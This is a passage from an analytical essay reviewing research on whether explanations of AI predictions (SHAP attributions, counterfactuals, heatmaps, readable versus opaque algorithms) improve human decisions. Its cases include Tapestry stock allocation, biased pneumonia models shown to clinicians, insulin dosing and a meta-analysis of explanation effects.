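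With the prediction and explanation on the screen, only the interval group estimated prices more accurately than people without explanations, by about 0.16 standard deviations. The three types of explanation did not differ significantly, so the data do not support the claim that intervals are better than single values. Röber and colleagues treat the better estimates as a sign that people understood the model, but people could have improved just as much simply by staying closer to the displayed prediction.

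As a more direct test, participants then guessed what the model would predict for 20 new houses. None of the explanations improved their guesses. In the final round, they chose for each house whether to let the model estimate the price or do it themselves. The interval group chose the model significantly more often than the group without explanations, at least when the description of the house was complete. These participants relied on the model more without being better at predicting its estimates. That isn't necessarily over-reliance, because people tended to make larger errors when they made their own estimates.

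### Why an attribution is not an effect

Feature attributions can lead people to similar mistakes, even though they aren't phrased as "if" statements. SHAP, one of the most widely used methods, starts from the model's average prediction, takes a person's features into account one at a time, and records how far each one moves the prediction. Because the result can depend on the order, SHAP averages over all possible orders.

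Here is an invented world in which the sums are easy. Half of all employees have a degree and half work in finance, and the two are unrelated. Everyone earns £20,000, plus £10,000 for a degree and £20,000 for working in finance. People rent a penthouse if they earn at least £40,000, which means that everyone in finance does and nobody else does. A model that knows about degrees and penthouses, but not about finance, can predict every salary exactly:

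predicted salary = £20,000 + £10,000 × degree + £20,000 × penthouse,

where each feature is 1 for people who have it and 0 for people who don't.

The average prediction is £35,000. Tom has no degree, which brings his prediction down to £30,000, and no penthouse, which brings it down to £20,000. His attributions are therefore −£5,000 for the degree and −£10,000 for the penthouse. Taking the features in the other order gives the same result.

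| Feature Tom lacks | Attribution | Change in his predicted salary if he got it | Change in his real salary if he got it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree | −£5,000 | +£10,000 | +£10,000 |
| Penthouse | −£10,000 | +£20,000 | £0 |

The attribution for the degree is only half as large as the degree's effect on the prediction, because it compares Tom with the average employee and half of employees have a degree. The penthouse gets the larger attribution, although renting one would not raise his pay. Nothing is wrong with the model or the arithmetic, but the attributions measure how Tom's prediction differs from the average, and Tom wants to know what would change his pay.

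*FADO* (2026) points out that a real cause may also receive a low attribution if it works through another feature, even though changing that cause would have a large effect. If a training course got people jobs in finance, and the model used both the course and the job as inputs, the job would get the credit. Tom might then conclude that the course didn't help.

Even the sign of a SHAP attribution can mislead people about which way to change a feature. *Counterfactual explainability and analysis of variance* (2024) uses an outcome that is the product of two independent features, each equally likely to be −1 or +1. Suppose a model computes that product, and the first feature is −1 and the second is +1, so the output is −1. The average output is 0, and knowing just one of the features leaves the expected output at 0, so SHAP splits the difference of −1 equally and gives each feature −0.5. Although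 the two attributions are identical, someone who wanted to raise the output would have to either increase the first feature or decrease the second.

Attribution methods also disagree with each other when applied to large models. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median correlation between two methods' feature rankings was below 0.5. Methods that agree can still be wrong. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared three methods on features inside a neural network. The methods' results correlated with each other at 0.42 to 0.80 but corresponded poorly to the effects of intervening on those features.

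### Answers that the explanation does not contain

People do make the mistake about signs. For *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people without training in machine learning about a model that scored applications for a higher credit-card limit. All nine could read from the attributions which features mattered most and which had lowered the applicant's score. But four also used the attributions to infer which way a feature should change. One reasoned that three features had contributed negatively, "so their values were low and we need to increase them". Counterfactual explanations led seven people to a different error. They assumed that the features in the smallest sufficient change had mattered most to the original score.

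Xuan and colleagues call such explanations leaky, by analogy with software that hides its inner workings until a user needs to know about them. An explanation leaves out how a method produced it, which does no harm until someone has a question the explanation doesn't cover. People then fill the gap with assumptions without noticing.

The researchers measured how common this is in an online study of 316 people. Each participant answered ten questions about one type of explanation and could always choose "cannot tell from this explanation", the right answer to six of them. People who saw feature attributions with a brief note explaining them got 67.6% of the answerable questions right, but recognised only 28.7% of the unanswerable ones. The gap is large, even though the scoring is a little harsh, since someone who knows that late payments hurt a credit score could give a sensible answer about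 the model and still be marked wrong.

Other participants had first practised with a chatbot that told them when a question went beyond the explanation, and why. They recognised 49.7% of the unanswerable questions. Those who practised with a version that also supplied an explanation suited to the question recognised 65.7%, even without the chatbot during the test. Their accuracy on the answerable questions also rose, to about 80%, so they hadn't just learned to answer "cannot tell" more often.

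### Beliefs that outlast the explanation

Xuan and colleagues asked only about the model. *Expl(AI)ned* (Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz, 2023), the study of real-estate professionals mentioned earlier, examined beliefs about the world and whether changes in them persist once the AI is gone. The 153 professionals estimated how much a balcony, the city and the share of Green voters in the district each added to or took off an apartment's price per square metre. After pricing eight other apartments, they answered the same questions again without any help. Those who had priced the apartments unaided changed their answers by €166 on average, those who had seen an AI's predictions by €165, and those who had also seen SHAP attributions by €299, in the direction of the attributions.

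So the explanations had a lasting effect on what these experts believed, while the predictions had almost none. The Green vote presumably goes along with whatever makes a district expensive and doesn't raise prices itself, but the study didn't measure whether the experts saw it as a cause or just as a useful sign. The experts' new beliefs followed the attributions about 50% more closely when their initial beliefs had matched the attributions on the direction of the effect.

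In a companion experiment with 607 members of the public, this selectiveness cost people money. Participants saw ten personal traits of each borrower and decided whether to invest with them, knowing the borrower might keep the money. Without help, they made the more profitable choice about 60% of the time. They did so 63.1% of the time with an AI's predictions, but 57.5% of the time with both predictions and LIME explanations. The gap remained after the researchers removed the AI (62.7% against 56.5%).

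Most of the damage involved very competitive borrowers. Participants already distrusted them, and the explanations showed that competitiveness lowered the predicted chance of repayment. When the AI predicted that one of these borrowers would repay, people with explanations overruled it 46.5% of the time, compared with 21.2% for people without explanations. The prediction already took competitiveness into account, so the people who overruled it because of competitiveness were in effect counting it twice. Step 3 of the claim is that people who don't understand a model will follow it uncritically, but here the people with more insight into the model rejected good advice more often.

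Something similar may have happened in a field experiment that Wan, Belo and colleagues (2024) report in *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It*. Counsellors at a public employment service used a model to judge who was at risk of long-term unemployment. They made worse decisions when the explanation showed a feature that conflicted with their own beliefs. Wan and colleagues think the conflict drew attention to that feature and away from other relevant ones, so the counsellors gave it too much causal weight.

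### Right about the model and wrong about the world

A single counterfactual explanation can improve one of the two kinds of causal reasoning in step 2, reasoning about the model, while worsening the other, reasoning about the world. Someone who reads the sentence about the office plant can answer a what-if question about the AI instead of guessing, but is also more likely to give Tom useless advice. A doctor who learns that a pneumonia patient's predicted risk would have been higher without asthma faces the same problem, and a mistake there could harm the patient.

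None of these experiments measured both kinds of reasoning in the same people, so we don't know how often a gain in one comes with a loss in the other. Tešić and Hahn could have tested this by also asking a few questions about what the AI would predict for Tom's colleagues. The results with their note and with Xuan and colleagues' chatbot suggest that people can avoid at least some of the loss if they learn what an explanation leaves out.

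Using an interpretable model wouldn't remove the problem, because anyone who can follow a model can work out these counterfactuals themselves. Lipton's borrowers would find their credit-limit trick more easily if their scores came from a readable points system.

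## Stock allocation with a readable and an unreadable algorithm

If step 3 of the claim is right, people should follow a model more closely when they don't understand it. This happened in a field study at a large fashion company, but not in the apartment-price experiments. The company's employees made better decisions by following the model more closely, because its advice was good.

### Two algorithms for one job

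Tapestry is a New York fashion company whose brands at the time of the study were Coach, Kate Spade and Stuart Weitzman. Its allocators decide how many of each product to send to each shop. A shop that gets too few bags loses sales, and another shop could have sold any surplus. *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) compared two algorithms that advised the allocators. Each algorithm advised on half of the decisions, according to *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms* (Brown), an article from the business school where Kellogg works.

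The readable algorithm was a weighted average of the previous three weeks' sales. As an invented example, suppose the weights were 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, starting with the most recent week. A shop that had sold 12, 9 and 6 bags in those weeks would get a forecast of 6 + 2.7 + 1.2 = 9.9, or about ten bags. The unreadable algorithm used machine learning to find patterns in 16 weeks of data, which included sales promotions and holidays. Both algorithms gave advice that conflicted with the allocators' first judgements.

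When conditions seemed highly uncertain to them, allocators accepted more of the unreadable algorithm's recommendations and performed better with it, although the two algorithms were about equally good. When they overruled the readable one, shops ran out of stock more often, sold fewer items and took in less money. Brown reports the direction of these differences but not their size. The study is an MIT working paper. Its first author's Georgetown University staff page, *Tim DeStefano*, lists it under SSRN, a website where researchers share papers, without naming a journal.

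### Why the allocators overruled what they could read

The result puzzled the researchers, so they held 31 interviews with 14 employees, ten of whom made allocation decisions. When the readable algorithm produced a surprising figure, allocators tried to work out why, often built a story about how the inputs had led to it, and then overruled the recommendation. DeStefano and colleagues call this overconfident troubleshooting, because they think the allocators believed they understood complex processes better than they did. *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (2022) similarly describes people reading explanations that list features as causal models, and filling them in with what they already believe.

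Allocators could not examine the unreadable algorithm's calculations, but they were reassured that colleagues with the same knowledge and experience had helped develop and test it. The researchers call this social proofing, and they attribute the higher acceptance to both this reassurance and the allocators' inability to examine the calculations.

That explanation is plausible, but it comes from what people said afterward, and the experiment can't confirm it. The algorithms differed in how much information they used as well as in how readable they were. An allocator may have overruled the three-week average because it didn't reflect a coming holiday, which the other algorithm could take into account. To isolate the effect of readability, the company could have given all the allocators the same average and hidden the formula from half of them. It could have tested social proof separately by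 telling only some allocators that colleagues had helped choose the formula.

### Sales and demand

Some overruling of a sales average would be good causal reasoning. When a shop runs out of stock its sales fall, even if customers want as much as before. Suppose customers want ten bags every week. The shop sells ten in the first week, sells four in the second before it runs out, and sells none in the third because the shelf is empty. With the same invented weights, the forecast is 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.2 × 10 = 3.2 bags. An allocator who knows about the empty shelf should send about ten. (Tapestry may have corrected its sales figures for this.)

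People can also misjudge demand when the algorithm estimates it correctly. *Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment* describes censorship bias, in which someone treats sales from a period with a stockout as the full demand. The system's proposal then looks too high, so the person orders less and makes another stockout more likely. The extra stockouts at Tapestry are consistent with this mistake, but sending the right total to the wrong shops would also cause them.

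The formula helps only a little here. Anyone can see that it uses sales, but they need to know from outside the model that an empty shelf holds sales down, just as they needed outside knowledge for the asthma rule.

### One set of forecasts, three descriptions

*The Risk of Algorithm Transparency* (Haubitz, Lehmann and colleagues, 2021), from the University of Cologne, reports cleaner tests, in which the advice was identical and only its description varied. The first involved 450 students in an operations management class. About 95% said they would want to know how an algorithm worked if it advised them on a managerial task. The students then chose which spare parts to stock within a weight limit. The algorithm ranked the parts by value per unit of weight and selected them in that order until it reached the limit, which in these cases gave the best possible answer. Students who read this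 explanation followed the advice less often than students who didn't.

*Keep It Mystic?*, by Lehmann, Haubitz and colleagues, found similar results in a forecasting task. Explaining a simple, optimal algorithm improved people's understanding of it, but they used its advice less and made worse forecasts.

The team's next experiment added a complex algorithm. The 509 participants, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, saw a chart of each of ten products' demand over ten periods and forecast demand in the eleventh. They then saw an algorithm's forecasts and could revise their own. They were paid 50 cents, plus up to 10 cents per product for accuracy.

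One group learned only that an algorithm had made the forecasts. Another learned that the algorithm averaged the ten periods, and saw the formula. The last group learned that the algorithm was a neural network and got all the calculations needed to reproduce its forecasts. The researchers had trained the network on 100,000 similar demand histories, and for these ten products it gave the same forecasts as the average.

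| What people learned about the algorithm | Self-rated understanding (1 to 7) | Weight of advice | Error of final forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.65 | 49% | 111 units |
| It takes an average | 6.36 | 36% | 135 units |
| It is a neural network | 4.64 | 56% | 107 units |

A weight of 49% means people moved, on average, about halfway from their first estimate to the algorithm's. The algorithm's own error was 66 units, so on average people in every group would have done better by copying it. The difference in error between the network group and the group that learned nothing could be due to chance, but the group that knew about the average clearly did worse.

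In these results, less understanding did not always go with more reliance. The people who saw the average felt they understood the algorithm best and followed it least, but those who saw the network's calculations felt they understood it better than those who had learned nothing, and followed it more. These are self-ratings, and some people in the network group may have overestimated their understanding. The average group's high ratings are more plausible, because an average is easy to understand.

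In *The risk of algorithm transparency* (Lehmann, Haubitz and colleagues, 2022), the journal version of this work, people who knew the algorithm was an average ignored its advice in 42% of decisions, compared with 23% for people who had learned nothing about it. Revealing the formula therefore led many people to stop using the advice altogether, rather than making everyone a little more cautious.

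### Too simple for the task

After their final forecasts, participants who had seen an algorithm's workings rated its complexity on a seven-point scale, where 4 meant appropriate for the task. The mean rating was 3.02 for the average and 4.55 for the network. Below 4, each one-point drop in the rating went with a drop of about 15 percentage points in the weight of advice. Above 4, the weight barely changed, so people who found an algorithm needlessly complicated still used it. Once Haubitz and colleagues accounted for these ratings, it made no clear difference which algorithm people had seen.

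This evidence is weaker because people gave their ratings after they had used or ignored the advice. Someone who had just ignored it may have justified that decision by calling the algorithm too simple.

A second experiment, in the 2022 paper, is more convincing because the researchers changed what people knew about the task. They told all participants in advance that demand for each product fluctuated randomly around a constant level, which made averaging an obviously sensible method. The complex algorithm was now a regression that fitted a trend line and tested whether the trend was real. This time the three groups gave the advice similar weight and made similar errors. The mean error was 121 units for people who knew the algorithm used an average and 118 for those who had learned nothing about the algorithm.

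So people aren't put off by a formula just because it is simple. In the first experiment, participants had only a jagged line of ten points, where it is easy to see a trend or a cycle that isn't there. An average ignores both, so someone who thought they saw a trend had a fair reason to discount the average, and couldn't have known that a neural network would produce the same number. They were mistaken about what drives demand.

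This suggests that the allocators at Tapestry may instead have understood the three-week average but thought it too crude for a business with holidays and promotions. That would also fit their preference for the unreadable algorithm when demand seemed highly uncertain. If they still overruled the average too often, the reason would have been overconfidence in their own forecasts rather than in their understanding of the algorithm.

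### An explanation that nobody opens

In these studies, people who had seen how a simple algorithm works relied on it less than, or about as much as, people who had not. But a false sense of understanding can lead people to rely on an algorithm without good reason. In *Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency*, Ostinelli, Bonezzi and Lisjak (2024) report that people who merely believe they can get an explanation of an algorithm feel that they understand it, even if they never read the explanation. Ostinelli and colleagues think that having this option makes people feel empowered.

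A lending app might include a link labelled "How we calculate your offer". Most customers would never click it, but they might trust the offer more because it's there. Unlike an allocator who has read a formula, these customers haven't seen anything they could disagree with. If the Cologne results carry over to lending, customers who did click the link and found a plain average might trust the offer less than before.

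For step 3, this means that people can rely on a system without good reason even when they don't feel confused by it. It also makes people's reported understanding a poor test of transparency, because a link to an empty page would pass.

General knowledge of AI seems to have a different effect. Harvard Business Review's *Why Understanding AI Doesn't Necessarily Lead People to Embrace It* reports that the more people know about AI, the less likely they are to embrace it. This agrees with step 3, but knowing about AI in general doesn't mean being able to follow a particular model, and people who embrace a technology don't necessarily follow its bad advice.

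### When following the advice more often pays

Greater reliance helped at Tapestry because the algorithms gave good advice. We need to know how well people do without advice to work out how bad it would have to be before greater reliance did harm. The earlier formula was for yes-or-no questions, where anyone who rejects wrong advice is right, but an allocator who rejects a stock figure still has to find a better one.

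Suppose that the algorithm is wrong in a share *e* of cases, that allocators accept its advice with probability *r*, and that their own figure is right with probability *h* when they overrule it. If they choose at random when to overrule, the share of right decisions is

*r*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *r*)*h*.

Raising acceptance from *r*₁ to *r*₂ therefore changes the share of right decisions by

(*r*₂ − *r*₁)(1 − *e* − *h*).

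This is positive as long as the algorithm is right more often than the allocators are.

The table below uses invented numbers. The allocators are right 60% of the time on their own. They accept 80% of the advice from an unreadable algorithm and 50% from a readable one, and both algorithms have the same error rate. In the last column, which is more favourable to readability, allocators still accept half of the readable algorithm's right advice but only a tenth of its wrong advice.

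| Algorithm's error rate | Unreadable: right decisions per 1,000 | Readable, overruled at random | Readable, overruled with discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 840 | 750 | 774 |
| 20% | 760 | 700 | 748 |
| 30% | 680 | 650 | 722 |
| 40% | 600 | 600 | 696 |
| 50% | 520 | 550 | 670 |

If people overrule at random, the unreadable algorithm leads to better decisions until its error rate reaches 40%, where it is only as good as the allocators. If they overrule with discernment, the readable algorithm leads to better decisions once the error rate reaches about 22%, even though the algorithm is still right much more often than the allocators.

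When the error rate is 10%, both versions of the readable algorithm lead to worse decisions than the unreadable one. A field study with good algorithms can therefore find that the readable one makes decisions worse, even if it makes people much better at recognising bad advice. To detect that improvement, the researchers would have had to separate the cases in which the algorithms were right from those in which they were wrong. The last column may be too generous to the readable algorithm, because visible weights sometimes made bad advice harder to catch in the apartment-price experiments. But high reliance can do damage when the advice is bad, as it did when researchers gave clinicians a faulty model.

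Experience may not solve the problem either. Allen and Choudhury, in *Algorithm-Augmented Work and Domain Experience*, argue that people with more experience are better at identifying inaccurate predictions but also more averse to accurate ones, so people with moderate experience should do best with an algorithm. In the table's terms, more experienced people accept less wrong advice but also less right advice, and whether experience helps depends on how often the algorithm is wrong.

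Part of step 3 still holds. Allocators did defer more to the algorithm they couldn't read, and they might have deferred in the same way to a bad one. But the causal stories that led to worse decisions came from people who could read the algorithm. Allocators also didn't necessarily accept the unreadable one uncritically. If colleagues who know the job have tested a system, people have a reason to expect good advice from it, and relying on it is sensible under the standard of judging people's strategy instead of the outcome.

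Managers often ignore algorithms, which is the opposite of the problem described in step 3. IESE Insight describes research by Anna Saez de Tejada Cuenca and Felipe Caro on an algorithm that recommended clearance prices at the fashion chain Zara. In a pilot, managers who followed it increased clearance revenue by almost 6%. After Zara introduced the system worldwide, managers ignored its recommendations, sometimes more than half the time. Under the formula above, if managers overrule the algorithm at random, accepting half as many recommendations halves its benefit.

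To decide how far to follow an algorithm, managers need some idea of its error rate, which they can get from its past results but not from its formula, even if they can read it. In a prediction task, *Will We Trust What We Don’t Understand?* found that interpretability brought no robust increase in trust, while showing people how the predictions had turned out had a larger and more reliable effect. But a retailer's past results are incomplete. Managers can count the unsold bags when a store is sent too many, but if it runs out, the sales figures don't include the customers who left without buying.

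## Clinicians advised by a biased model, and what pooled studies of explanations show

Allocators at Tapestry gained by following an algorithm they couldn't interpret, because its advice was good. In a study published in JAMA in 2023, Sarah Jabbour of the University of Michigan and her colleagues tested what happens when an opaque model gives medical professionals bad advice. Half of the participants also saw explanations that exposed the model's fault.

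### A pneumonia score that depended on age

The 457 participants were doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. They worked at hospitals in 13 states, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024), a US government agency's summary of the study. In an online survey, they reviewed the symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure, whose lungs couldn't get enough oxygen into the blood. Participants judged how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung condition.

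The Hospitalist reports that participants diagnosed two patients without help and then six with advice from an AI model. For a ninth patient, a hypothetical colleague gave them the right answer. The model was sound for three of the six AI-advised patients and deliberately biased for the other three. Live Science's *Biased AI can make doctors' diagnoses less accurate* describes two of the biases. One model exaggerated the chance of pneumonia in patients over 80, and another exaggerated the chance of heart failure in patients with obesity.

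The model scored each diagnosis from 0 to 100. Whenever a score reached 50, the half of participants who got explanations also saw a heatmap, a feature attribution that colours the parts of the X-ray that mattered most to the prediction. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the researchers produced the age bias by training a model to estimate age from X-rays and presenting its output as a pneumonia score. Its heatmaps therefore highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs.

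| Advice | Accuracy without heatmaps | Accuracy with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | – |
| Sound model | 75.9% | 77.5% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 64.0% |

The sound model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points on its own and by 4.4 with heatmaps. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points. Heatmaps recovered 2.3 of those points, which could be due to chance, according to Healthcare Dive. Participants chose the right treatment 70.3% of the time without AI and 55.1% with the biased model, whether or not they saw heatmaps.

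Suppose a hospital used a model that was sound for most patients but biased for a share *q* of them. If these figures held there, the model's advice would change overall accuracy, in percentage points, by

2.9(1 − *q*) − 11.3*q* = 2.9 − 14.2*q*.

This is positive as long as the bias affects fewer than about one patient in five. The hospital could therefore find that its clinicians had become more accurate overall, even though they were making many more mistakes with patients over 80.

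### Why the heatmaps didn't help

The experiment comes close to a fair test of step 3, the claim that people who reason badly about a model's causes follow it uncritically, because the model was wrong and all the clinicians had symptoms and laboratory results that could have made them doubt it. Half of the clinicians could also see that the model was responding to the wrong part of the X-ray.

To use that clue, a clinician had to notice that the colour lay outside the lungs, realise that this area had produced the score, and then disregard the score. Many may have failed at the second step. Nearly 67% of participants didn't know that models could be systematically biased, Healthcare Dive reports, so they may have taken the coloured bones for a flaw in the picture. A heatmap also shows only where a model found something, so a clinician can't tell from a coloured vertebra that the model is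 responding to age.

If that is what happened, poor causal reasoning about the model contributed to the harm, as we would expect if the claim were true. But nobody in the experiment got a readable model, so we don't know whether one would have prevented the harm. This would be easy to test, because the age bias is a single rule. A points score that added many points for being over 80 would make the bias easy to see. Some clinicians would probably object to the rule, while others might find it sensible, since pneumonia is more common in old people.

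The results might have been different with real patients instead of descriptions in a survey. Also, none of the participants were radiologists, who are more used to reading X-rays but wouldn't usually make these decisions. On the other hand, the researchers made the biases obvious on purpose, and subtler ones would be harder to catch.

### Neurosurgeons and a model that was usually right

Jin, Fatehi and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, tested a model that had not been deliberately impaired. They asked 35 neurosurgeons in Canada, 21 of them residents, to judge from 25 brain scans whether each patient's glioma, a type of brain tumour, was a glioblastoma (the highest grade) or a lower-grade glioma. For each scan, the neurosurgeons gave their own answer, saw the model's prediction and answered again, then saw a heatmap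 and gave a final answer.

The neurosurgeons' average accuracy was 82.5% on their own, 87.7% with the model's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and the heatmap. The first increase was statistically significant (p = 0.002), but the second could easily be due to chance (p = 0.35). The model was right on 22 of the 25 scans, or 88%, so the neurosurgeons would have done about as well by copying it. They improved mainly by moving toward the model's answers. To do much better than the model, they would have had to catch some of its three mistakes.

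The main problem here may not have been that the heatmaps misdescribed the model, which is Rudin's objection to post-hoc explanations. The researchers had compared 16 heatmap methods and picked the one that best reflected the model's decision process. But a plausible heatmap didn't mean that the prediction was right. When the neurosurgeons rated how well each heatmap agreed with their own judgement, from 0 to 10, one heatmap for a wrong prediction averaged 6.65, while one for a correct prediction averaged 3.13.

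Jin and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps lacked the reasons and descriptions of clinical features that doctors needed to recognise a mistake. Neurosurgeons can already see where a tumour is, so highlighting it doesn't help them much with grading it. The doctors also always saw the heatmap last, after they had answered twice, so they may have been reluctant to change their minds again.

### Insulin doses with true and false explanations

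A heatmap may be a poor kind of explanation. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) instead tested lists of the facts that had raised or lowered a recommended dose, such as recent blood sugar readings. Eight clinicians chose insulin doses for 40 hospital patients, first alone, then with a neural network's recommendation, and then with the recommendation and an explanation. The researchers compared the clinicians' doses with those of three specialists.

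| Help | Average error in dose | Confidence (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.14 units | 7.18 |
| Recommended dose | 1.01 units | 7.79 |
| Recommended dose and explanation | 0.89 units | 8.49 |

The improvement from adding explanations to the recommended dose could be due to chance. Some of it may come from practice, because the clinicians saw the same patients each time, at least a week apart. Clinicians with one to three years of experience benefited most from the full system, while the more experienced group's accuracy barely changed.

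For ten cases, the researchers secretly replaced the explanation with a false one. They shuffled the facts and their supposed effects, and experts checked that none of the results made medical sense. The recommended dose still came from the same model. The false explanations reduced the benefit of the system and sometimes made it harmful, especially for the less experienced clinicians. So the clinicians did pay attention to the content of the explanations, which the heatmap studies could not show.

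It is less clear that the clinicians reasoned badly. The researchers measured benefit with a score that combined accuracy and confidence, so a clinician who became less sure of a good dose after reading a nonsensical reason for it would presumably score lower, even though the doubt was reasonable.

The true explanations raise a different concern, because the researchers had changed them without changing the network that recommended the doses. After experts reviewed earlier versions, the researchers added penalties that steered the explanation method away from anything that clashed with medical knowledge. In one example, a patient's insulin dose before lunch had dropped from 6 units to 3, and their blood sugar after lunch had risen. The original explanation treated this combination as a reason to lower the dose, while the corrected one treated it as a reason to raise the dose, as a doctor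 would.

The original explanation may have described the network wrongly. But if the network really was lowering the dose for that reason, the correction hid a dangerous fault. The pneumonia researchers found the asthma problem because they could see something in their model that doctors thought was odd. An explanation method that removes whatever doctors would find odd could prevent such discoveries.

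### More trust, but not necessarily fewer mistakes

Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which health professionals evaluated explanations. Explanations increased trust in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it directly, and 23 of the 34 studies that measured decisions reported a benefit. The second figure overstates how much explanations help, because the review cites the neurosurgeons' rise from 82.5% to 88.5% as a benefit, and nearly all of that rise came from the model's prediction.

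Only six of the 51 studies directly tested whether explanations made people less likely to accept wrong advice. Two found that they did, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. Most of the 51 studies were small, with ten or fewer clinicians.

A larger experiment on mammograms, by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues (2023), fell outside the review's main count because people had designed the explanations by hand. It included 92 radiologists, who made 2,760 decisions. As Ud Din and colleagues report, neither heatmaps alone nor heatmaps with numbers reduced the radiologists' reliance on incorrect suggestions. (Some newer experiments give radiologists explanations that a language model has written.)

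### What an effect of 0.09 means

Counting positive and negative studies ignores how large their effects were. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) is a meta-analysis that pools results from 27 articles. Its main comparison covers 7,706 people who got an AI's advice with or without an explanation. All of them did tasks with right and wrong answers, such as judging whether a review was positive or whether a defendant would reoffend.

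The studies used different tasks, and ten percentage points might be a large difference on one but a small difference on another. A meta-analysis therefore puts them on a common scale:

effect size = (average score with explanations − average score without) / standard deviation of people's scores.

Explanations had an average effect of 0.09 standard deviations, where the standard deviation measures how much scores vary from person to person. If people's accuracy on a task had a standard deviation of ten percentage points, this effect would raise the average by 0.9 points, or about one more right answer in every 110 decisions. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person with explanations would beat a randomly chosen person without them about 52.5% of the time, compared with 50% if explanations did nothing.

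An effect this small is easy to miss in one experiment. Researchers would need about 1,900 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. This helps explain why individual studies have produced conflicting results on whether explanations work.

The average also depends on how carefully researchers ran the studies. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, which here means flaws that could distort its results. A study could get a worse rating if, for example, the researchers didn't explain how they assigned people to groups, or if they excluded more than a tenth of their participants.

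| Risk of bias | Average effect of adding explanations |
|---|---|
| Low | 0.05 |
| Some concerns | 0.11 |
| High | 0.28 |

The effect in the low-risk studies was not statistically significant (p = 0.38). The margin of error runs from −0.04 to 0.14, so these studies are compatible with a slight harm or a small benefit, but not with a large average benefit. Even this estimate may be slightly too high, because a study could count as low-risk without having published its analysis plan in advance.

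By comparison, people who had both advice and explanations did 0.52 standard deviations better than people with no help. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from the advice. The type of explanation made no clear difference. The average effect was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for explanations based on similar examples and −0.02 for counterfactual explanations. This analysis didn't examine how counterfactual explanations affect causal beliefs.

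There is some evidence that the near-zero average does not hide settings in which explanations help a lot. About half of the variation between results was more than chance would produce, but most of this excess disappeared when Haag removed five unusual results. The average effect stayed small, at 0.10.

Accuracy can also stay the same while reliance changes. Suppose a hypothetical AI answers 75% of yes-or-no questions correctly. Explanations make people follow its right advice 84% of the time instead of 80%, and its wrong advice 52% of the time instead of 40%. In every hundred decisions, people gain three correct ones by following more of the right advice and lose three by following more of the wrong advice, so over-reliance rises while accuracy stays the same.

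The meta-analysis gives little support to the hope that adding explanations to an opaque model will improve decisions. Most of the explanations it covered were post hoc, so it doesn't test step 4, the recommendation to use interpretable models instead. Haag suggests comparing post hoc explanations with interpretable models once more experiments on interpretable models are available. The meta-analysis also left out tasks in which people predict a model's output, so explanations could still improve people's understanding of a model without improving their decisions.

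### When checking is cheaper than deciding

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that many experiments found no benefit from explanations because the explanations didn't save people any work. In one earlier experiment, people answered questions about a passage with the help of written explanations that took about as much effort to read as the passage itself. In another, people estimated the calories in a photographed meal, and the explanation listed ingredients whose calories they still had to guess. When checking an answer is as hard as finding one, many people just accept the AI's suggestion.

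In this account, over-reliance is a choice based on costs and benefits. A simplified version shows how it works. Suppose the AI is wrong with probability *p*, correcting a mistake is worth *v*, and checking takes effort that a person values at *c*. If checking always reveals a mistake, it is worthwhile when

*pv* > *c*.

For example, if the AI is wrong 20% of the time and a right answer earns an extra ten cents, checking is worth two cents on average. Someone who would rather lose two cents than check will follow the AI, including when it is wrong, though they may understand that it makes mistakes. This explanation for over-reliance differs from the one in step 3, which is poor causal reasoning.

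Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the account in five studies, in which a total of 731 people tried to find the way out of mazes with help from a simulated AI. Explanations made no difference to over-reliance in easy mazes, but in harder ones, people who got explanations followed wrong advice less often than people who saw only the AI's answer. Explanations that were easier to understand reduced over-reliance more, and so did paying people more for correct answers. In the last study, people put a higher monetary value on an explanation when the maze was hard or the explanation was easy to follow.

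These results show that explanations can reduce over-reliance without rules that force people to think. In earlier work, such rules, for example making people wait before they see an explanation, reduced over-reliance but also made people follow good advice less often. Mazes are an unusually favourable case, though, because anyone can trace a proposed route and see whether it runs into a wall. A neurosurgeon can't confirm a tumour's grade from a coloured patch in this way.

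The results with the biased X-ray model are harder to explain this way. Seeing that the colour is on the bones takes little effort, and a wrong diagnosis can matter a great deal to a real patient, although less was at stake in a survey. An easy check therefore doesn't seem to be enough if people don't know what a fault looks like. Knowledge of the subject may help them recognise one. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, describes a study of skin diseases in which non-experts deferred to an AI's wrong advice while clinicians caught its errors. But the clinicians in the X-ray experiment also had medical knowledge, and most of them apparently lacked the knowledge of AI models they needed.

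More recent experiments test the account only indirectly. Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2025) gave 28 clinicians increasingly detailed explanations of breast cancer predictions. According to Ud Din and colleagues, the extra detail made the explanations harder to understand and lowered diagnostic accuracy. Accuracy could have fallen because harder explanations discourage checking, but distraction could have the same effect.

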